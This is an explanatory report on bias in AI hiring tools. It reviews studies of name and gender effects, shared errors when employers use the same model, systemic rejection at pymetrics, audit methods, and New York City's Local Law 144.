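Removing names and pronouns does not make a résumé anonymous. In the *PNAS* study, a program could still identify a résumé's intended gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers had removed direct references to gender. Models had written these résumés from prompts that stated the applicant's gender, so a person's own résumé may reveal less. But an applicant who tells a chatbot their gender could receive a résumé that reveals it even in an anonymous screening.

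Hobbies and languages can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues used such details in résumés to suggest different demographic groups, and the benefit of including them varied with the group. A second language may be relevant, since it is useful in many jobs. Hobbies seldom are, and an employer could leave them out of the text given to the model. Dialect, which Törnberg's models penalised, is harder to remove.

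### Why the results conflict

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 the same profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs, changing only the name. The models had to decide whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, selected only the candidate with the White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. It also favoured men by 1.92 points.

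None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names or men. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between generations of models, which is reasonable, but only one of the models they tested is from the older generation.

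An average gap also understates how much names matter. Llama 3.1-8B gave different answers to the two names in 15% of pairs (3,643), but its average gap was only 3.0 points because most of these differences cancelled out. Its answers apparently depended on the particular names as well as on race.

The main studies also asked models to do different things:

| Study | Decision | Signal of identity | Effect of being a woman |
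|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choose one of two | Statement on the résumé | Advantage in all post-trained models |
| Rozado | Choose one of two | Name | Advantage in all 22 models |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to one profile | Name | Advantage in most models since 2024 |
| *Automating inequality?* | Score and pay | Statement or name | Depends on the occupation |

Asking a model to choose between two people tends to enlarge its preference, as in Rozado's study. This may help explain why every GPT-5 model favoured women in the study by Wang and colleagues, while GPT-5.4-mini was neutral in the study by Gao and colleagues, where it answered yes or no.

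The effect of a person's identity can also depend on how the model learns it. In the *PNAS* study, stating the applicant's gender did not always have the same effect as giving a name. A statement is unambiguous, but it may also activate what the model learned about discrimination in post-training. Real applicants seldom state their race on a résumé, so the effects that Wang and colleagues measured could be larger or smaller in practice.

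The results for different occupations are the hardest to reconcile. Women did better in nearly every profession Rozado tested. Wang and colleagues found that women's advantage grew with an occupation's pay, but reported no significant link with its share of women. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a preference for women among Mexican applicants for chief financial officer. The *PNAS* study found a preference for men in some male-dominated occupations. *FAIRE* found weak signs of the same pattern in GPT-4o, which scored male names slightly higher in IT and female names very slightly higher in human resources. Newer models and forced choices may have produced a general preference for women strong enough to hide these differences between occupations, but no study has varied all these conditions together.

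Results for Black men conflict even more directly. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Wang and colleagues found no such interaction between race and gender. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for men and women combined, which could hide a penalty for Black men.

Older kinds of screening software may also remove applicants before a newer model assesses them. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* and Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* both report that Black men fared worst in simulated screening. Brookings describes the method as retrieval, the kind of automatic first selection that *ConFit v3* makes. A later model's preference for Black applicants can't help those already removed at this stage.

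### Stereotypes formed during use

In nearly all of these audits, the model made each decision with no memory of earlier applicants. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) reports on a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago in which models learned from experience during a simulated hiring process. The applicants belonged to invented ethnic groups, so the training data could not contain stereotypes about them. The models still came to sort the groups into different kinds of job, and did worse than human participants.

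A system with a record of which past hires went well could develop such a preference from a few early successes. If the first two good accountants came from one group, it might keep choosing accountants from that group and never collect evidence about how those from other groups would have done. Swapping names on a single résumé before the system goes into use would not reveal this.

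## Replacing human assessors: which errors go and which arrive

A language model has no nephew looking for work and no old classmates to help. It may still judge badly, so an employer that replaces its recruiters with a model may only exchange one set of errors for another. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Human assessors favour some people for reasons unrelated to their work.
2. Models lack the personal ties behind much of that favouritism.
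3. Models make errors of their own.
4. Employers that use the same model share its errors.

If all four are true, replacing human recruiters removes favouritism that varies from one recruiter to the next but introduces errors that can affect the same applicant at one employer after another.

Staff ratings give some support to the first two premises. In Rilke and Sliwka's experiment, human raters became more generous when a bonus was at stake, but GPT-5-mini did not. However, a model can favour some people even without personal ties to them. GPT-4o preferred the summaries it wrote of applicants to those the applicants wrote themselves, and all nine models in *Justice in Judgment* favoured famous universities. Wang and colleagues found that models reverse employers' racial preference rather than removing it.

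### The same interviews, marked twice

The most direct comparison of human and AI assessment comes from a field experiment led from Monash University. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial scoring program mark the same job interviews. In 2024 they advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, received 3,296 applications, and invited 2,535 of the applicants to record answers to five questions, such as how they had dealt with a stressful situation. The main analysis covers 1,019 people who recorded answers.

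Four experienced recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the program read only the transcripts. Both used the same criteria. The program combines RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model, with a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. It is not a prompted LLM judge.

Compared with the recruiters, the program scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher and under-represented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants) 0.21 higher. This changed the shortlists:

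| Group | Share of all interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | Program's top 25% | Program's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

If men and women gave equally good interviews, the recruiters' shortlist was fairer than the program's top 25%, because it had 4 points too many men while the program's had 11 points too few. The table therefore doesn't establish that the program corrected a human bias. But women may have done better on average, since they were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and those who did may have been unusually keen.

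To find out whose marks were more accurate, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. The table shows how much an applicant's chance of each outcome rose, in percentage points, when a score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome after about a year | Program's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 | +1.2 |
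| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The program's score predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters' score did, though neither predicted them well. The program's score explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, compared with 0.6% for the recruiters' score. When both scores were included in the same analysis, the program's advantage was clearly significant only for seniority.

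Part of this advantage may come from averaging. The program learned from the combined ratings of many experts, while most applicants got their human mark from a single recruiter. An average of several recruiters might also have predicted better than one recruiter. The outcomes are also an imperfect measure of ability, because other employers decided who got those jobs. More than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used the same interview platform. An applicant whose answers suit the program may therefore have found work partly because another employer used it too.

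The experiment also measured three human weaknesses:

- Recruiters seemed to anchor on the first answer. Their marks for the first question correlated above 0.80 with their marks for each later one, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the program. Adding the later marks barely improved the prediction of who found a new job.
- Recruiters' marks drifted during the day. They were lowest in the late morning and rose again in the evening, although the applicants came in random order. Marks given later in the day also predicted less.
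- Recruiters compressed their marks. Nearly half fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and so many applicants tied for the highest marks that the recruiters' top 10% and top 25% were the same people.

The program's marks were steady through the day and more spread out than the human assessors' marks. With essays, however, language models compressed their marks more than teachers did, so score compression can occur with either kind of assessor. Human markers may also favour longer writing.

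The recruiters didn't know the applicants and had no stake in who got the job, so the experiment can't show how much using a program would reduce favouritism towards friends. With only four recruiters, the gap between men and women could reflect the habits of one or two of them. Because the recruiters saw or heard the applicants, accent, voice or appearance may have affected their marks. Having the recruiters mark the transcripts too would separate the effect of the assessor from the effect of the recording.

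Automation also changed who reached the assessment. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of a small group invited to a live online interview and 85% of a group who only had to confirm their interest. Telling applicants that an AI would do the marking lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from the recorded format, which an employer could use with human markers or avoid.

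### An AI interviewer and human judges

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 70,000 applicants. The AI only conducted the interviews. Human recruiters assessed every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment did not test AI judging. According to an earlier version of the paper, the recruiters also had each applicant's result on a standardised test.

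A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that 53,660 applicants were assigned directly to either a human or the AI.

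Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer from recruiters than those interviewed by people (112 offers per 1,000 applicants instead of 100, for example). More of them also started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more relevant information. This is good evidence for letting an AI ask the questions. To test AI judging, a study would need a model to choose among the same applicants and some way to compare its choices with the recruiters'.

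*Better Together* (2025) comes somewhat closer, because its AI interviewer also wrote a report on each candidate's skills. But recruiters still reviewed the candidates, with access to both the report and the résumé. Only about a quarter of the people invited completed the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes.

### Four employers and one model

Shared errors can harm applicants even if a model is as accurate as the people it replaces. Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four use one model with the same error rate, and it gives each applicant the same verdict every time, the chance is 20%.

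| Outcome for qualified applicants | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by any given employer | 20% | 20% |
| Rejected by all four | 0.16% | 20% |
| Accepted by all four | 41% | 80% |

Of 10,000 qualified people, 16 are rejected by every employer when the employers judge independently, and 2,000 when they share a model. Each employer rejects 2,000 of them either way, so none would notice a difference. With the shared model, twice as many people also get an offer from every employer.

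Partly shared mistakes are almost as serious. Suppose that all four employers reject the same 10% of qualified people, and each independently rejects another 10% by mistake. About 10% of qualified people would still be rejected everywhere, because all four employers would almost never make independent mistakes about the same person.

Real employers that use the same model won't reach identical verdicts, because they have different vacancies, prompts and pass marks. Scores also vary at random. Kinsky's résumé, whose score varied widely within one program, would eventually have passed at some employer. This randomness makes a single score unfair, but it also protects applicants from rejection by every employer.

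### Different models with similar errors

Employers that use different models may still share errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

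Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because a mistake in the human rating shows up as an error in both models.

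In a simulation, every employer had the same vacancy and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, they would interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%. Some of those left out were presumably unsuitable, so these percentages are not rates of wrongful rejection.

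Kim and colleagues also found a benefit for some applicants. They simulated a market in which each employer hired one person and each applicant could take one job. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found work were more likely to get an employer they preferred, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. The remaining jobs went to other applicants. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random.

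Applicants left out of every first shortlist can therefore still find work, provided that employers go further down their lists until they fill their vacancies. Being left out is more serious when there are far more applicants than jobs. The newest models in these hiring simulations date from 2024, but if the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, more accurate models will agree with each other even more.

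### How post-training makes models agree

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models from different companies before and after post-training. The models chose between two invented applicants in each of 760 pairings across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age, and had each model judge every version 20 times. They counted this applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

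The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen between the two applicants at random, it would have been about 1%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications. An applicant whom nine models reject may well be the weaker of the two, so the rise partly reflects better judgment. If the models always agreed on the better applicant, about half of the applicants in this test would be excluded.

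Agreement about age is harder to defend. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. Afterwards, they excluded 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35.

Whether post-training increased inequality depends on how it is measured. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, which supports the researchers' conclusion that inequality increased. But the ratio of the worst-treated group's rate to the best-treated group's fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The profiles contained less detail than real résumés. None of the models was larger than 35 billion parameters, so leading commercial models might behave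 differently.

### Rejections at 156 employers

The largest study of systemic rejection with real applicants concerns pymetrics, whose software is not an LLM. Applicants played up to 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then recommended applicants or advised against them.

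Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. They counted applicants the models did not recommend as rejected, because employers with thousands of applications per position were unlikely to look beyond the recommended ones. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants.

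Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, about 3% would be. Among people who applied for ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and also found far more systemic rejection than chance would produce.

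The applicants' records help explain this. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one day's poor results counted in every application it assessed during that time. The employers therefore shared both the assessment company and the evidence about each applicant. Employers using an LLM judge that reads a new cover letter for each job would share less of the evidence.

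The comparison with chance doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused all of the extra rejections, because four recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicant. In response, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier study that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where systemic rejection was almost exactly as common as chance predicts. But the researchers in that study had made the applicants equally appealing, which removed the main reason for independent employers to agree. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants, who differ in ability, as they apply to employers that don't share a vendor.

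Pymetrics also re-ran its models on a random sample of applicants and could recover results for 939 people on 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, but some people would have had to apply widely to get a recommendation. When the researchers simulated applications to related jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

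The study also found racial gaps that did not show in the overall figures. American regulators look more closely at a selection procedure when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people.

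Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from every model, and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher. A failed test is a reason to investigate and does not by itself make the selection illegal. But it shows that a vendor can look fair on average while a large share of its Black applicants are assessed by a model that selects them much less often.

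### Biases learned from experience

Models can also form new biases from their own hiring results, as Sky TG24 reported in July 2026. The study behind that report is by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people:

1. A fictional city has a vacancy, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor.
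2. Four people apply, one from each of four invented groups: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.
3. The player picks one and learns at once whether the hire succeeded.
4. The game continues for 40 rounds, and the player tries to get as many successes as possible.

The player did not know that every hire had a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job. Any belief that one group suited a job better was therefore false. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had already studied how people form such beliefs in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*.

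Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into the four types of job. If p is the share of a group's jobs that belong to one type, the index is:

stratification = 2 + average over groups of [sum of p × log₂(p) over the four types]

The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly across all four job types, 1 if each group is split evenly between two, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring would score about 0.25, because 40 hires will be somewhat uneven by chance.

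Human players averaged 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 without written reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. These figures measure how strongly players sorted the groups over the whole game, not how quickly, so they don't establish that models form biases faster than people.

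The game also did not penalize bias, because the success rate was 90% for everyone and a player lost nothing by sticking to the first group that did well. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10%, the models tried more groups and sorted them less, though most still sorted them more than chance would. Raising the temperature made little difference. The most reliable remedy was to make diversity part of the stated goal, which suggests that the models had been pursuing the original goal too narrowly.

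Which group ended up in which job varied between runs about as much as it did between people. This complicates the premise that employers using the same model share its errors. Two employers with the same learning agent could develop opposite prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one might do well at the other. But an auditor who tested one employer's agent would learn little about the other's.

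### Finding and correcting a consistent bias

Defenders of automated assessment can accept that models are biased and still prefer them to human assessors. A recruiter's favouritism is hard to detect because it is spread over thousands of private decisions. A model repeats the same mistake whenever anyone tests for it, and its developer can correct it for every employer at once.

The pymetrics study shows how useful repeatability is. Running the same applicants through 495 models would be impossible with 495 recruiters, who would tire, remember earlier cases and need paying. Correcting a model may also improve its users' decisions. In an experiment described in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when choosing without advice, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time. Wilson,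 one of the researchers, thought this influence could be beneficial because well-tuned models could make people's decisions fairer, but it also means that an uncorrected model can bias people who would otherwise have chosen fairly.

The racial gaps at pymetrics were easy to detect in principle, but outsiders found them only after they got access to the data and examined each position separately. Neither an applicant nor an employer that sees only its own vacancies can do that analysis. Until someone does, every employer that relies on the model repeats the error.

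The pymetrics models also gave the same result every time for the same input, which LLM judges often don't. Identical CVs got different scores on both platforms that Privacy International tested. An agent that learns from experience can also acquire a bias after passing an audit. Repeated tests can still reveal an LLM's average bias, but an instruction meant to correct it may overshoot, as happened in Mao and colleagues' study and in *Automating inequality?*.

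The reply is therefore strongest for a fixed scoring program that has a known bias and whose owner lets others test it. It is weaker for a chatbot whose behaviour depends on the prompt and changes with each new version. Experiments with invented applications can measure human favouritism too, but they are slow and can't replay a recruiter's past decisions.

Correcting a bias between groups would not solve the four employers' problem either. Suppose their shared model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. It treats the two groups alike, but all four employers still reject the same 20% of qualified applicants. To change that, the employers would have to make less similar decisions, for instance by using different models or drawing lots among applicants close to the pass mark. Different models would probably help only in part, since they share many errors, and drawing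 lots would sometimes pass over the better applicant.

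## Audits, human review and the law

The usual audit of a hiring tool compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. It can show that a model passes fewer women than men, but not that the model favours the first CV it reads or the wording of a particular chatbot. Detecting those biases takes experiments on the model, and neither New York City's law on hiring tools nor the EU's AI Act clearly requires such experiments.

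### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

New York City requires impact ratios to be calculated for automated hiring tools. In an example from *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84.

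Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. This means that a practice disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended. The tool in the example passes for Black applicants. Its lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, because it selected 7 of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the result is weak evidence either way. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as these women do.

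Many LLM judges score applicants but leave the selection to someone else. For these, the city uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The median can be far from the employer's pass mark. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

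Score compression makes the median an even worse dividing line, because many applicants can tie on it. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. They counted applicants as selected if they scored at or above the median, and GPT-4o selected 68% of both men and women. At most half of applicants can score above a median, so roughly 18% or more must have scored exactly the median. Under the city's definition, none of them would count as selected.

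For eight of the nine models, the lowest ratio for any racial group was below 0.8. This doesn't prove that the models were biased, because the groups contained different people with different experience. Anzenberg and colleagues also work for Eightfold, whose hiring software had the best result, with a lowest ratio of 0.957.

### What group rates leave out

In an extreme case, a model could choose candidates entirely by their order and still have a perfect impact ratio. Suppose it compares 100 men with 100 women, one man and one woman at a time, and always picks whoever comes first, regardless of qualifications. If men come first in half of the pairs, the model selects 50 men and 50 women, so the impact ratio is 1.00.

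The ratio can also hide a preference for text written with ChatGPT. If 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women used ChatGPT, and the model selected exactly those 80 people, the ratio would again be 1.00, even though nobody who wrote unaided was selected. If more men than women had used ChatGPT, the ratio would fall below 1, but it wouldn't show that ChatGPT use was the reason.

The calculation uses only each applicant's group and result, so it can't show whether file order or chatbot use affected the outcome. An employer could log the order in which its software read the files, but it seldom knows which applicants used a chatbot, or which one. Combining results from many jobs can also hide racial gaps in individual positions, as it did with pymetrics.

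### Six tests of a judge

A better way to audit is to copy real applications, change one feature at a time and see how the verdict changes. The first five tests below do this, and the sixth compares scores with what people go on to do.

| Test | What it isolates | Result to report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score identical files repeatedly | Random variation | Spread of scores, and share of applicants who sometimes pass and sometimes fail | Any bias that is the same every time |
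| Swap the order of two applicants | Position bias | Share of choices won by first place, and share of verdicts that change beyond chance | Order effects within one application |
| Rewrite the same facts with several tools | Preference for certain wording | Average score for each tool minus the average for all | Whether the favoured wording is better |
| Pad the text without adding facts | Length bias | Average change in score | Whether the judge rewards useful detail |
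| Change names or other identity cues | Group favouritism | Average gap in scores, and share of pairs with different verdicts | Cues left unchanged, such as dialect |
| Compare scores with later job or course results | Accuracy | Correlation between scores and results | How rejected people would have done |

Repeating identical files has to come first, because every other result has to stand out from random variation like that in Privacy International's test.

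The rewriting test needs at least two judges to distinguish self-preference from a preference for better writing. Pagan and colleagues' audit of eleven writers and nine judges is the fullest example of this method.

Asking a model for its opinions is no substitute for testing it on applications. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with statements about work, such as that one gender makes better managers. They also asked about the reverse of each statement and subtracted that answer from the first, so a model that agreed with everything would show no preference. Over 12 languages and 30 rewordings of the instructions, all ten favoured older workers over younger ones. But in the experiment by Bone and colleagues, post-training made models less likely to choose older applicants. The two studies used different sets of models, but an employer that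 relied on stated opinions could get even the direction of a bias wrong.

### An audit for 200 applicants

Suppose a firm receives 200 applications for a customer service job. A language model marks each one from 0 to 100, and the best 40 go on to a second stage, where the model compares them in pairs to choose 20 for interview. The firm could audit this system as follows:

1. **Repetition.** Score all 200 applications five times, and count the people who make the top 40 in some runs but not in others (1,000 requests).
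2. **Order.** Draw 200 of the 780 possible pairs of finalists, and show each pair twice in each order (800 requests).
3. **Writing tools.** Choose 60 applications, mostly near the cut-off. Have the judge's own model, a competing model and a small free one each revise all 60 without adding facts. Score every revision three times (540 requests).
4. **Length.** Make two longer versions of the same 60 applications, one with padding and one with the same number of words of relevant new detail. Score each three times (360 requests).
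5. **Identity.** Put four names on each of the 200 applications, suggesting a man and a woman from each of two ethnic groups, and score every version three times (2,400 requests).
6. **Later results.** Interview ten people picked at random from the 180 whom the model turned down, along with the 20 it chose, without telling the interviewers who is who. Keep the scores of everyone hired, and compare them with performance at work a year later.

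The first five steps take 5,100 requests. Anzenberg and colleagues paid $10.50 per 1,000 applications with GPT-4o and $21 with Claude 3.5. At those prices, the requests would cost roughly $50 to $110, or a little more because pairs are longer. Staff time costs far more, because someone has to check that the 180 revisions and 120 longer versions contain the right facts, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each.

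The firm also needs to know how small a bias the audit could detect. If σ is the typical variation (standard deviation) in repeated scores for one file, k is the number of times the model scores each version and n is the number of files, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is:

margin = 1.96 × σ × √(2/k) / √n

With σ = 4 points and three scores per version, the margin of error is about 0.5 points for the 200 files in the identity test and 0.8 points for the 60 files in the writing test. Both margins will be wider if the change helps some applicants and hurts others. In the order test, the margin on the share of choices going to the candidate listed first is at most about 7 percentage points if the pairs are independent. A share as large as the 63.5% that Rozado found would be clearly different from 50%, but one as small as the 52.3% for "Candidate A" could go unnoticed.

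A bias of two points is hard to interpret by itself, so the firm should also count how many of the 40 places would go to different people as a result. It should decide beforehand how many changes it will tolerate, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever number it finds.

Accuracy is the hardest thing to check with so few people. If none of the ten randomly chosen people proves suitable, the firm still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that about a quarter of the 180 are. The firm also hires too few people in one round to calculate a meaningful correlation, so it would have to combine several rounds. A university can check essay marks more easily, because students go on to get course results whatever mark the model gave them.

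### When the model or prompt changes

An audit applies only to the system the firm tested. On the same applications, the lowest racial impact ratio Anzenberg and colleagues found was 0.640 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.786 for its o4-mini. The lowest gender ratio was 0.997 for GPT-4o but 0.873 for GPT-4.1, so a newer version doesn't necessarily treat groups more equally. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the margin of error on GPT-4o's racial ratio was ±0.07.

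The prompt matters too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, changing the instructions roughly halved two models' salary gaps. Testing a chatbot through its public website would reveal little about recruitment software built on the same model, because the software adds its own prompt, extracts text from the CV and may filter applicants before running the model.

The firm should record the model version, prompt and settings with each audit, and repeat the tests after any of them changes. Because a vendor may update a model without telling its customers, the firm could also rescore 50 stored applications every week, three times each. By the formula above, this would detect an average shift of about one point. It would miss a new bias that raised some scores and lowered others by the same amount, so the firm should still run the full set of tests after a known update.

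### People who check the model's advice

Many employers rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes. In a survey quoted by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online in the United States.

Participants completed four rounds of screening, and the experiment covered 16 kinds of job. In each round they read a job description and five CVs, then picked three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two of them men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian Student Union, suggested each candidate's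 race.

Participants received no advice in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one race. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the recommendations, and they based the moderate bias on rates they had measured in real models.

Participants agreed with severely biased advice roughly 90% of the time. Moderately biased advice also led them to favour whichever group it favoured, while those given neutral advice chose the groups equally often. Wilson and colleagues found that biased advice could sway even people who considered it low in quality or unimportant.

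Because four of the candidates were equally good, participants could follow the advice without choosing anyone worse. The experiment shows that reviewers may fail to correct a preference among equally good candidates, but not that they would accept an unqualified one. The participants were also online volunteers with no stake in the choice, and experienced recruiters might follow the advice less often. Still, order and wording matter most in close decisions, so this is a serious weakness in human review.

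The effect was smaller among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. Taking the test could make them 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about status. The published summary doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. For example, a 40% chance would rise to about 45% in the first case and 53% in the second. Either way, much of the effect probably remained.

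Order effects and preferences for certain tools would be harder still for a reviewer to notice. A recruiter who sees only a finished ranking doesn't know the order in which the model read the applications or how it would have scored the same facts worded differently. Recruiters could score some applications before seeing the model's scores and read a random sample of those it rejected, though the experiment tested neither practice.

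### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using such a tool to screen job applicants or employees considered for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

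The audit must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it a "disparate impact audit" rather than a "bias audit", the law's term, because it measures only disparate impact. The audit need not cover age or disability, although models penalised older and disabled applicants in the studies by Bone and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. It also need not test for effects of order, length or writing tools.

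*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), says the requirements are a minimum, so auditors may go further. They normally have to use records of real applicants, and may not guess anyone's race or sex. If there are too few records, they can use test data. DCWP sets no requirements for that data, so it could include counterfactual pairs. The guide also lets employers that hire for different jobs share one audit, which could hide a gap in any single job.

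Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to change or stop using the tool, whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rule on audits doesn't require a new audit when the model or prompt changes, so an employer could switch models and rely on the old results for months.

Many tools fall outside the law because it applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies largely judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for published audits up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

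Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could add up if the city enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The federal government is moving to withdraw the rules behind these calculations. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, has since sent a plan to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The city's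 formula would survive because it is in the city's own rule. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers could still be liable for disparate impact.

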